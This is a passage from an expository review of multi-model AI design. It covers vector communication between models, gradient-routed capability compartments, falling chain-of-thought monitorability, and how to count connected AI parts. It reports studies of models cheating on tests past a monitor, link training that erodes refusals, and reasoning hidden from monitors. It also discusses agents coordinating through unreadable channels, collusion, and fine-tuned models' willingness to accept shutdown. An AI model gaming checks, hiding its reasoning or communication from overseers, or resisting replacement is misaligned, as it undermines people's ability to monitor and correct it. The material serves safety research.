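The sender's full cache grows as it reads more. In CacheBack, a method from Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), the receiver sends a short description of what it needs, and the system passes on only the matching parts of the sender's cache. In one test, this left out 75% of the cache.

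| Method | Accuracy compared with text | Cost compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sharing | Higher in 48 of 57 subjects on a knowledge test | Less than a quarter of the computation |
| Cache-to-Cache | 3.1 to 5.4 points higher on average | About 2.5 times as fast |
| LatentMAS | 2.8% to 4.6% higher on average | 4 to 4.3 times as fast, with 71–84% fewer tokens |
| CacheBack | 14.7 points higher on one set of questions | 3.2 times as fast |

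These are the developers' own results, mostly with open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters. The methods need access to a model's internals, which companies that sell online access to their models do not normally give. Exchanging text sometimes worked better. On school mathematics problems, two Llama models that debated in words got 75% right, compared with 64% for activation sharing.

### How much fits and how much arrives

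A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6, bits. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, the size of a hidden state in the larger of those two Llama models, holds up to 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. In a test reported in *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026), the caches came to about 279 megabytes per question, or over two billion bits. A 500-token text message carries at most about 8,300 bits.

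These figures are upper bounds, and a receiver can use far less information. In DIAL, for example, messages during training were ordinary numbers, which could in principle hold many bits each, but the researchers added so much random noise that only about one bit got through reliably.

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested what receivers take from a cache by swapping it for one from a different question. They first gave the sender four made-up facts that the receiver needed. With the right cache, LatentMAS on Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly. With a cache from a sender that had seen irrelevant facts, it got 23–25% right, about the same as guessing among four options.

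On the same test, Cache-to-Cache got about 23% right with either the correct cache or a swapped one, although the receiver was right almost every time when the facts were in its prompt as text. The channel therefore failed to deliver four short facts, even though it has room for millions of bits. The researchers tested only the released version, and one trained for this kind of task might do better.

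On ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone, replacing the cache that LatentMAS passed on with one from another question made little difference to accuracy. In seven comparisons with Qwen3 models, the swap changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points, the average advantage over text that Zou and colleagues had reported for the same arrangement. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4.

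Zhang and Emu (2026) reported more mixed results in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* On hard mathematics problems, the message raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points. About 8 of those points remained when the message came from a different problem, so only about 7 depended on its content, though the test had just 60 problems. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that the receiver kept about three quarters of Cache-to-Cache's gain over ordinary fine-tuning when the sender was a second copy of the receiver.

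Much of the reported gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from extra computation or a helpful change in the receiver's input, and a designer might get it without connecting two models. The savings in time are more certain. Latent communication helps most when the sender has information the receiver cannot derive. Brito and Baquero divided the evidence for each question among several specialists, and a coordinator combined their contributions. The coordinator answered 34% of 65 questions exactly right with caches and 23% with text. When they removed an essential specialist, 10 of 21 correct answers became wrong, so the caches did carry evidence.

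### What people lose when they cannot read the channel

If a planner writes to a searcher in words, a person can stop a bad instruction, a program can check it against rules, and investigators can read it after an accident. A log of vectors doesn't directly allow any of this. Vectors also can't pass CaMeL's kind of check, which requires the answer to be an email address or one of a few options. Shah had this loss in mind when he objected to Drexler's idea of services that exchange vectors.

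Sharing a full cache also undermines the separation of knowledge between modules. An executor that receives one piece of a task in words does not learn the user's original request, but one that receives the planner's cache gets a trace of everything the planner has read. *LCGuard* (2026) notes that safety checks on a team's outputs and tool calls do not limit what private information its caches carry, and proposes altering the caches so that less of it is recoverable. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, list privacy as a possible benefit of sharing caches, since nobody has to write the content out as text. This may hide private information from a person who reads the log, but it does not hide it from the receiving model.

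Readable text doesn't give people full insight into a model either. A model's message may not state its real reasons. A search module could write that it chose a source for its reliability when it had taken the first result. Text can also carry information that a reader doesn't notice, as the number lists did when they passed one model's favourite animal on to another.

But even if the sender's explanation is false, a text channel gives the receiver only words, and a person can check their claims against the facts. This protection is lost when the sender also passes vectors. In Brito and Baquero's system, each specialist model wrote a short statement for a checker and sent a cache to the coordinator. When the researchers damaged the caches, the checker missed it because the statements still looked plausible.

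Attempts to decode the vectors are at an early stage. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that turns an agent's hidden states into text. *HyLaT* (2026), which describes a system that sends both text and vectors, reports that the vectors cluster by subject and that agents pay close attention to each other's vectors. It cautions, however, that attention patterns do not explain what causes an answer. Ramesh and Li suggest translating a vector by observing what a receiver believes after getting it. Any such translation can leave out something the receiver uses, so trusting it would require showing that the receiver behaves the same way when it gets only the translated content.

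### Refusals and faults

A trained channel can weaken safety training without changing either model. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) tested this in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* by connecting small language models with trainable links, which convert one model's hidden states into inputs for another. They trained only the links, on harmless tasks, and compared each team with the same models communicating in text. Each team's harm score is its average on four tests of how far it complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

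| Team | Harm score, text | Harm score, vectors | Mathematics, text | Mathematics, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 4.4 | 31.1 | 51.5% | 65.3% |
| Three models in a chain | 3.2 | 31.7 | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 | 80.6% | 76.8% |

In the two-model team, the chance that the receiver began its answer to a harmful request with a refusal fell from 84% with text to 29% with the trained link. The receiver could still refuse, since the harm score dropped from 31.1 to 1.6 when the researchers made its answer begin with the word "Sorry". Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that the links learned to push the receiver towards answering because their training rewarded correct answers and included nothing to preserve refusals.

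A developer who tested the models separately, or together but communicating in text, would have missed this. The remedy is to test the connected system and to include refusals when training the link between the models. The researchers also retrained links that had been deliberately made harmful, rewarding correct answers to harmless questions and penalising compliance with harmful ones. This greatly reduced harmful compliance without changing the models. The experiment doesn't show whether methods without trained links, such as LatentMAS, also weaken refusals.

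Faults also spread through these channels. When Cheng and colleagues gave the receiver a cache with the wrong facts, about 64% of its answers matched those facts, compared with 21–23% when the cache held irrelevant ones. A wrong text message can also mislead a receiver, but a person reading it can see that it is about a different question. In Brito and Baquero's experiments, some kinds of damage to the caches reduced the model team's accuracy to nearly zero.

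Their best defence was a cryptographic seal, which shows whether a cache has been altered since it left the sender. It accepted all 774 intact caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. But a seal cannot show whether the original content was sound, so it does not protect against a sender that is mistaken or has harmful goals.

### No channel, fixed fields, free text or vectors

| Channel | Most it can carry | What people can check | Main drawback |
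|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Each module's answer | Modules cannot use each other's knowledge |
| Fixed fields | log₂ k bits for a choice among k options | Every possible message, in advance | Designers must know what the receiver will need |
| Free text | About 16.6 bits per token | The whole message, but not the reasons behind it | Slow, and the sender may leave out what matters |
| Vectors | 65,536 bits per vector of the size above | Mainly how the connected system behaves | People cannot read the message |

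Ramesh and Li compared three of these options in two games, using two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. In one game, model A received the information that Alice was at the Acropolis of Athens, and model B had to name the country she was in. In the other, A received news about three companies, and B had to choose an investment.

| What B received | Countries | Investments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 54.3% |
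| A text message from A | 77% | 85.7% |
| One vector from A | 83% | 95.7% |
| A's whole prompt | 86% | 100% |

The text message did worse than the vector because of what A wrote, not because text has limited capacity. A could have copied its one-sentence prompt word for word, which would have given B everything in the last row. Better instructions to A might therefore close much of the gap, though the exchange would be somewhat slower.

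A fixed field would also have been enough for the first game. There are about 195 countries, so a country's name needs only 7.6 bits, and a program can check it against a list. But the designer would have to know beforehand that the question would be about countries. The investment game is harder to reduce to a field, because B has to weigh falling earnings against a lawsuit.

Fixed fields therefore suit routine exchanges, and text suits exchanges that nobody can specify in advance. The case for vectors is strongest when the sender holds a lot of evidence and speed matters. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports that the field is settling on text for final answers and justifications, and on vectors for exchanges between agents. People could then read what the agents tell them, but not the messages the agents could use to coordinate against them.

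## One model with removable compartments

An integrated model has no fixed boundaries between its abilities, but some researchers try to build them into its weights. A compartment is a set of weights that developers train to hold a particular capability so that they can switch that capability off.

Developers can't easily create compartments in a finished model because information from one training example spreads over many weights, and each weight helps to store many examples. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) calls this parameter entanglement. Deleting the weights that matter for virology also damages other abilities, so most work on compartments starts during training.

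### Why ordinary experts make poor compartments

Many large language models already contain separate blocks. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons, then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model such as EMO replaces the single MLP with many alternatives, called experts. A small router computes a score for every expert from the token's hidden state h, keeps the k best and adds up their outputs:

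y = Σᵢ gᵢ(h) · Eᵢ(h).

The sum runs over the k chosen experts, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(h) is the weight given to that output. With 64 experts and k = 2, each token uses only 1/32 of the experts' parameters, so a very large model needs little computation for its size.

This procedure doesn't tie an expert to a subject that people would recognise. Training adjusts the router and the experts together to predict the next token, so the experts can divide the work in any way that improves prediction. Watts and Sokol (2026) note in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* that experts often specialise in surface features of the tokens instead of skills. Developers also usually push the router to use all experts about equally (load balancing), which discourages a dedicated virology expert because few tokens concern virology. The router also chooses again at every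 layer, so a single word can pass through dozens of experts.

### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to control which weights learn from which data. Suppose developers set aside 80 neurons in each of several layers for virology, and the next word in the training text is "virus". One training step then goes as follows.

1. The whole network, including the 80 neurons, predicts the word as usual.
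2. A program works backwards from the loss to find how each part of the network contributed to the error.
3. In the chosen layers, the program multiplies each gradient by a mask, which is 1 for the 80 neurons and 0 for the others.
4. The program updates the weights with the gradients that remain, so in those layers only the 80 neurons learn from this word.

If G(v) is the gradient at neuron v, the calculation in the third step is

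G(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v,

where u runs over the neurons that v feeds into, and α(v, u) is the mask on that connection for this example. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. After training, the developers delete the 80 neurons.

Leaving virology texts out of the training data would be simpler, but it works only for texts that somebody has recognised as virology. Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing also works for some unlabelled texts, an effect they call absorption. Once labelled texts have taught the compartment something about viruses, the compartment helps to predict unlabelled texts on the subject. This leaves a smaller error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about viruses.

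The researchers tested this on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. They targeted stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the data. When they labelled only some of these stories, deleting the compartment harmed predictions on forest stories more than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data did. When they labelled all of them, filtering made the lost ability harder to restore by retraining. The method also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much data they routed.

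An older design, DEMix, gives each labelled subject its own expert and runs only that expert on the subject's text. It failed completely when labels were incomplete. Deleting the forest expert even improved predictions on forest stories. That expert had learned only from the labelled forest stories, while the general expert had learned from the unlabelled ones and the much larger set of other stories. Absorption seems to require the compartment to help predict unlabelled text as well.

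In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the compartment initially raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on hazardous biology, only about a tenth of the initial increase, and 0.03 higher on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the 0.18 figure, so the compartment held more than those words.

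### Masking the weights directly

Selective gradient masking, or SGTM, is a later version by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The program computes all gradients normally and discards some of them just before the update:

w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w.

Here m is 0 if w lies outside the compartment and the text has the target label, and 1 otherwise. This blocks some of the ways labelled text could still change the shared weights in the earlier method. On text that certainly lacks the target subject, the program switches the compartment off so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Text with no clear label trains all the weights.

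The first test removed Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters trained on stories in English and Spanish. In one run, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the compartment, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. About 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had therefore leaked into the shared weights. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

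The second test removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on the English Wikipedia. The compartment contained one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed biology articles from the training data, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but better at the related subjects than the strict filter did. It also reduced general knowledge by about as much as a 5–6% cut in training computation would.

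The researchers then retrained each model on biology until it matched a model with nothing removed. For comparison, they included RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject.

| How the developers removed biology | Training steps to relearn it | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
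| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data held about 137 million biology tokens (3.7% of 3.7 billion). Relearning after SGTM therefore took two thirds as much biology text as the model had first read, compared with a tenth after RMU. Some of SGTM's resistance came from the model's weaker general knowledge. When the researchers reduced a weakly filtered model's general knowledge to the same level, its relearning ended up following the same course as the SGTM model's.

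### Several compartments from one training run

SGTM produces two versions of a model, one with the capability and one without. Some uses call for more flexibility. In Anthropic's example, a vetted biosecurity laboratory might need a model that can discuss advanced virology, while other users get one that can't. With filtering, each such version requires its own training run.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to avoid that cost. Each layer has a large core MLP and one small compartment per subject, and its output is

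h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in).

E₁ is the core, which always runs, so m₁ is 1. The operators set every other mᵢ to 1 to run that compartment or 0 to turn it off. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, this one has no learned router.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and compartments for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The training data included about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. A virology text always updated the virology compartment, and half the time it also updated the shared weights. For a fifth of the general text, the training program switched on a random compartment, so that the shared weights would work equally well with or without one.

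The researchers measured the model's ability in each subject by a compute ratio, the share of ordinary training that an ordinary model would need to predict that subject equally well. In a smaller test on children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters, whose compartment was on, and 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose compartment was off. A model never trained on stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them.

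A ratio of 0.61 seems high for a capability that is supposed to have been removed. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which they can learn from other text. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio for removed subjects fell as size increased, with both GRAM and filtering. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

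Across the four subjects, GRAM's results were close to those of five separately filtered models. Training it took a fifth of the compute, and it used at most 10% more active weights in the MLP layers. It also resisted relearning about as well as the filtered models did, but the test allowed only half a million tokens per subject, and the researchers expect that more would partly restore the removed knowledge.

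A simpler method, training the core first and then adding a small LoRA adapter for each subject, did equally well on these measures. GRAM did better in two harder cases. With all four compartments on, its virology score held up, while the LoRA version's got worse. When only half of the training data had labels, removed subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM, compared with 0.85 with either LoRA or filtering.

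### Removing a habit

Compartments can also hold behaviour that a model picks up in reinforcement learning. A common example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Developers can use a monitor to detect and penalise it, but no monitor recognises every kind. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor differently.

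The developers add two small sets of neurons to every layer of a finished model and leave its original weights fixed. During training, a monitor flags some of the model's attempts but never changes the reward. Attempts that aren't flagged update both sets, while flagged attempts update only the second set, at double strength. The developers delete the second set after training.

In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles by writing a short program and returning a test for it. The model could cheat in three ways, but the monitor recognised only one of them, replacing the test with one that always passes. After ordinary training, the model cheated on most puzzles. When training penalised flagged attempts, it still cheated on about 26% of puzzles, using a method the monitor missed. With GRAFT, cheating of all kinds fell to almost zero after the removable neurons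 were deleted, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. Using the same two sets of neurons without routing left cheating at 22%, so adding and deleting neurons was not enough on its own.

The largest experiment trained a model with 32 billion parameters on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating sessions had labels. When Ward and colleagues then told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never cheated, while the original model cheated on about 30% of them. They concede that ignoring an instruction is not always desirable. Without the instruction to cheat, the cheating rate was below about 5% with most methods, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

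The deletion can also remove useful skills, because ordinary attempts train both sets. The researchers tested a model of 135 million parameters in six simple environments. When they left out the practice rounds in which the second set is switched off, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the environments.

### Less reasoning in readable text

These methods remove a capability before anyone uses the model. Watts and Sokol instead want to leave dangerous capabilities in place and watch when the model uses them. They are responding to a change in frontier models. These models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and companies run monitors that read it.

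OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and had more control over what its chain of thought contained. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still counts readable reasoning among its core research goals, but it concluded that developers need ways to audit a model that go beyond reading its chain of thought.

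A follow-up study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), traced part of the trend to ordinary progress. It examined perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = e^L,

where L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it down. Since the first phase of training exists to lower the loss, OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the same link and asked all frontier companies to publish their figures.

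The design of the network matters too. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking. According to draganover, Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs its hidden states through the same layers several times before producing a token. This lets it do more computation between written words.

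### A design for watching compartments

Watts and Sokol propose a model with three stages, which nobody has built yet. A general module, the commander, reads the input and plans. A router then sends each token either to a generalist module or to specialist modules for subjects such as virology and cyberattacks. The generalist module handles most work and has no dangerous capabilities. A final module, the interpreter, turns the results into output. The commander and the interpreter also contain labelled experts, for example for long-term planning and for reasoning about other minds.

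A monitor records which compartments each token used. Watts and Sokol expect combinations to be the most informative sign, such as heavy use of virology together with strategic planning. The operator could respond by switching off the virology module, requiring permission for further actions or handing the task to a weaker model. Watts and Sokol advise keeping refusal training outside the compartments, because otherwise switching one off could also remove the refusals.

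Watts and Sokol leave open whether the specialists may exchange information. Suppose a hospital asks for software that tracks mutations in a virus, a job that needs both programming and virology. If the router picks one specialist per token, the record shows which one did the work, and dangerous capabilities cannot combine directly. But the programming specialist then works without the virology specialist's intermediate results, and Watts and Sokol expect specialists on their own to be weaker at planning. The separation would also be incomplete, because the interpreter combines the results and every word the model writes goes back to the commander.

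Letting compartments exchange information would help with such jobs. The router could choose a different compartment at each layer, or extra connections could merge the hidden states of several compartments, much as separate models can pass each other vectors. The record would then show that the programming and virology compartments were both active, but not which one supplied the answer. A record of which one of eight compartments was active holds up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per token. If exchange kept all eight active at every token, the record would always be the same and would hold no information.

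Watts and Sokol suggest a compromise in which the router is biased against bringing in a dangerous module that the previous layer did not use. They hope to keep the performance loss below 10% and consider SGTM's 6% a reasonable guide. That figure comes from a model with 254 million parameters and a single compartment, so it is weak evidence for how much performance a frontier model with many compartments would lose.

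### Leaks, combinations and later training

The evidence on leakage is fairly good for removal. Little of the unlabelled Spanish reached the shared weights, and GRAM's core learned from half of the dangerous texts yet still came close to the results of filtering. Monitoring requires more evidence, because the deletion tests show that a capability suffers without its compartment, but not that the compartment is active whenever the model uses the capability. In GRAM, people set the switches, whereas the proposed design has a learned router that nobody has tested. If the commander has learned some virology, the record can fail to show when it uses that knowledge. Watts and Sokol reply that a model trained to use a specialist would probably still rely on it, because the specialist does the job better. Their first proposed experiment would test this on a small model.

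Compartments offer less protection when a dangerous ability combines harmless ones. General chemistry and planning may together be enough for a chemical weapon, and Cloud and colleagues point out that ordinary biology includes much of what a biological weapon requires. Removing a compartment that holds all of biology would deprive ordinary users of a useful subject, while removing a narrower one would leave much of the dangerous knowledge in the model. Drexler's plan to withhold capabilities from services has the same problem.

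Users can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' method, one commenter argued that removal still helps because a model might have to process millions of tokens to recover the missing knowledge. That makes misuse harder, though the protection weakens as models get better at learning from long texts.

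The effect of later training is the least studied problem. The GRAM models were trained only to predict text, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would strengthen the separation or weaken it. Companies put every commercial model through such training. If a model earns more reward when its shared weights hold some cybersecurity knowledge, ordinary training updates will put that knowledge there.

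Watts and Sokol would therefore label the tasks in reinforcement learning and keep masking gradients throughout, or train only the matching specialist and freeze everything else. GRAFT offers some support, since routing worked during reinforcement learning. But it created a new compartment for one habit on top of fixed weights, in tasks that took a single reply. It did not have to preserve compartments from earlier training while the whole model changed. Watts and Sokol also propose an experiment that would penalise a model for using a specialist and check whether the skill weakens or moves elsewhere. If it moves, a compartment that worked after the first phase of training might no longer hold the skill when the company releases the model.

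## When connected parts count as one system

Whether connected parts count as one system depends on what somebody needs to know or do. A compartment is a separate part for an operator who wants to switch it off by itself, but not for the training process, which adjusts it along with much of the network around it. The same applies to models on different machines. An engineer may ask how far a fault will spread. An operator who uses one model to check another needs to know whether both would make the same mistake, and whether one would cover for the other. A court that has to assign blame must answer the question "Which AI Did It?", which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask in a law article. They point out that a "single" agent is often a group of instances of several models.

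### Six tests

Six properties bear on these questions, and developers can check for each of them.

- Shared weights: trace each part back to the weights it started from. A flaw in shared weights affects every part that uses them.
- Training signals that cross the boundary: find out whether one part's mistake ever changes another part's weights, through a gradient or a shared reward. If so, the parts can develop habits together that nobody intended.
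- Strong interaction: change something in one part and measure how much, and how soon, the others change.
- A common objective: create a situation in which one part can do its own job better by exposing another, and see whether it does. The goals that matter are the ones the parts have learned.
- Choices that vary together: give the parts the same inputs without any contact and count how often they make the same choice, beyond what chance predicts. Superrational coordination would show up here, as would correlated failure.
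- Stopping or replacing one part alone: switch it off, or put another developer's model in its place, and see what else stops working.

### How strong is a strong interaction?

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962), in *The architecture of complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and poorly insulating partitions divide each room into cubicles. The temperature Tᵢ of cubicle i changes at the rate

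dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ · (Tⱼ − Tᵢ),

where rᵢⱼ measures how easily heat flows between cubicles i and j. In Simon's illustration, r is 100 across a partition and 1 or 2 through the wall between rooms.

Suppose two rooms, A and B, have two cubicles each, and r is 100 between the cubicles in a room and 1 between each cubicle and the one behind it in the other room. A temperature difference within a room then shrinks a hundred times as fast as the difference between the rooms, so if the first halves every minute, the second halves every 100 minutes.

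| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30° | 20° | 10° | 0° |
| 10 minutes | 24.3° | 24.3° | 5.7° | 5.7° |
| 500 minutes | 15.3° | 15.3° | 14.7° | 14.7° |

For the first few minutes, each room settles almost independently of the other. After that, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Simon says that the parts of such systems generally behave nearly independently in the short run, and that in the long run each depends on the others only in aggregate. If r were 100 through the room walls too, both differences would halve every minute, and the rooms would no longer be useful units.

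In a team of models that exchange text, each model works alone between messages, which gives an operator time to stop one before its error reaches the others. But if nobody steps in, a false figure in a shared file will eventually reach them all.

The links inside a model also carry far more information than the messages it sends. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which entity in a language model might count as a mind, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions when it processes its 101st token, and each link carries 128 numbers. A text message to another model carries one token at a time. By this measure, models that exchange text are nearly decomposable, but models that share their caches may not be.

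The volume of communication can be a misleading measure, though. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's essay, thought Simon was too optimistic about the weak links, because connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, some models became more willing to carry out harmful requests when a few words stated that a planner had approved the task. Testers therefore need to measure how much a message changes the receiver's behaviour as well as how many bits it contains.

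### Brains, groves and committees

Ngo remarks in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that each lobe of the brain could count as a service. Under these criteria, doing a different job is not enough to make a lobe a separate module. The lobes also have their own neurons, but they develop together, exchange signals constantly and serve the same person, and no surgeon can replace one.

Split-brain patients are a harder case. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. When Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga showed a picture only to the right half, the patient, whose speech depends on the left half, said that he had seen nothing, but his left hand could pick out the object. Some philosophers, such as Roland Puccetti, count two minds in such a patient. Tim Bayne argues for a single stream of consciousness, and Thomas Nagel concluded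 that no whole number of minds fits the evidence.

The six tests explain why people disagree about how many minds there are, but they don't settle the question. The operation removes most of the direct communication between the brain's halves, so one half can lack information that the other has. The halves still share a past, a body and most of their goals, and in daily life the patients mostly act as one person. Similarly, cutting the channel between two models that developers trained together stops new messages but doesn't undo what the models learned from each other.

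Plants can be just as hard to count. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* is named after an aspen grove in Utah, where about 47,000 genetically identical trees grow from one root system. A logger would count many trees, because cutting one down leaves the others standing, while a biologist worried about a disease that attacks their shared genes would count them as one. Kulveit argues that AI systems are often more like plants than like people in this respect.

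In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong imagined AIs with different skills and compatible motives, networked into a "super-committee" that people might simply call "an AI". Only one AI would have to learn each skill, because people could then copy it as often as they liked. The operator could probably still replace the committee's members one at a time. But AIs also need compatible motives and fast communication to collude, so anyone worried about collusion should count the committee as one system.

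A small experiment by Kulveit illustrates the problem with setting connected parts against each other. He held a toothpick in each hand and made his hands fence, with a point for every hit. He found it easy to stage a fake fight but hard to produce a real one, because whatever controls one hand has too much information about the other. He concludes that game theory gives different answers depending on who the players are. Two copies of one model in a debate might be separate players, or they might be more like two hands of the same player.

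### Consistent members, inconsistent group

As part of his case for services, Drexler claims that a system of rational agents is not necessarily a rational agent itself, according to Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. Shah adds in his summary of Drexler that much of game theory is about rational agents whose joint behaviour is strange.

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three judges who have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

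| | Valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge applies the law correctly, but the majority holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. In another example, three workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for giving it up, yet all three workers vote against it.

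Other voting rules have the same problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet three conditions and still guarantee group judgments that are complete, consistent, and include everything that follows from them. The rule must work for any combination of individually consistent members, treat all members alike, and decide every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

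The claim about AI concerns preferences as well as judgments. A rational agent, in the economist's sense, ranks outcomes so consistently that a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, can represent its choices. Suppose three modules choose among plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function would then need

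u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which is impossible. The claim that a system of rational agents need not be a rational agent is therefore correct.

This inconsistency is less reassuring than it sounds, because groups can remove it in several ways, as List and Pettit describe. The judges can vote only on the two premises and accept whatever follows, which makes the defendant liable. A group can also let one member decide, much as companies do with their directors, or its members can discuss the matter until their views are close enough that the conflict disappears.

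Teams of language models often have an orchestrator with the authority to decide, and often consist of copies of one model, which tend to start with similar views. Both features make the team behave more like a single agent. *Collective Wisdom*, a paper on group judgments, also links agency to organisation, saying that a well-organised expert panel may qualify as a simple kind of agent but a random crowd of pedestrians does not.

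Inconsistency is also a weak safeguard. A team of AIs can carry out a harmful plan without having a utility function, just as a court whose opinions contradict each other can still order a defendant to pay.

### What "I" refers to in a language model

To count copies of a language model, we need some idea of what one model is. The weights, an obvious candidate, are a poor fit because they don't change during a conversation and they produce very different behaviour in different conversations. Hardware is no better a candidate, according to Beckmann and Butlin. A company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while the same chip serves other people's conversations.

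In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people talk to a virtual entity, which he calls a thread, bound to the memory of one conversation. On this view, the thread survives even if the company switches to a different model halfway through the conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin would count a new individual if a different model took over partway through a conversation. In their example, Claude has to write a line that rhymes with "grab it", and a representation of the word "rabbit" becomes active inside the model before it writes the line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text but not that representation, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Moving the conversation to a new server with the same model is different, because that model rebuilds nearly the same internal states from the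 text.

Jonathan Birch, also a philosopher, thinks the connection between one step and the next is too weak for any individual to persist through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks that a model reuses its earlier internal states, which links the steps. They also take seriously the idea that the individual is a persona, a stable character that can appear in many conversations. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. An operator worried about collusion would have reason to count such a persona as a single opponent, even if it appears in a thousand conversations.

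A model's choices can also depend on what it has learned to call "I". Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open-weight models on short questions and answers about what they are. Depending on the version, a model learned that it is its weights, its model family, its goal, its preferences, or the single process now running. The training answers stated what "I" refers to and when it ends, but included no wishes. The researchers then asked each model whether an identical deployment elsewhere was itself, and whether it would agree to be shut down and replaced.

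| What "I" refers to | Calls an identical copy "me" | Accepts an identical copy as replacement | Accepts an unrelated model as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
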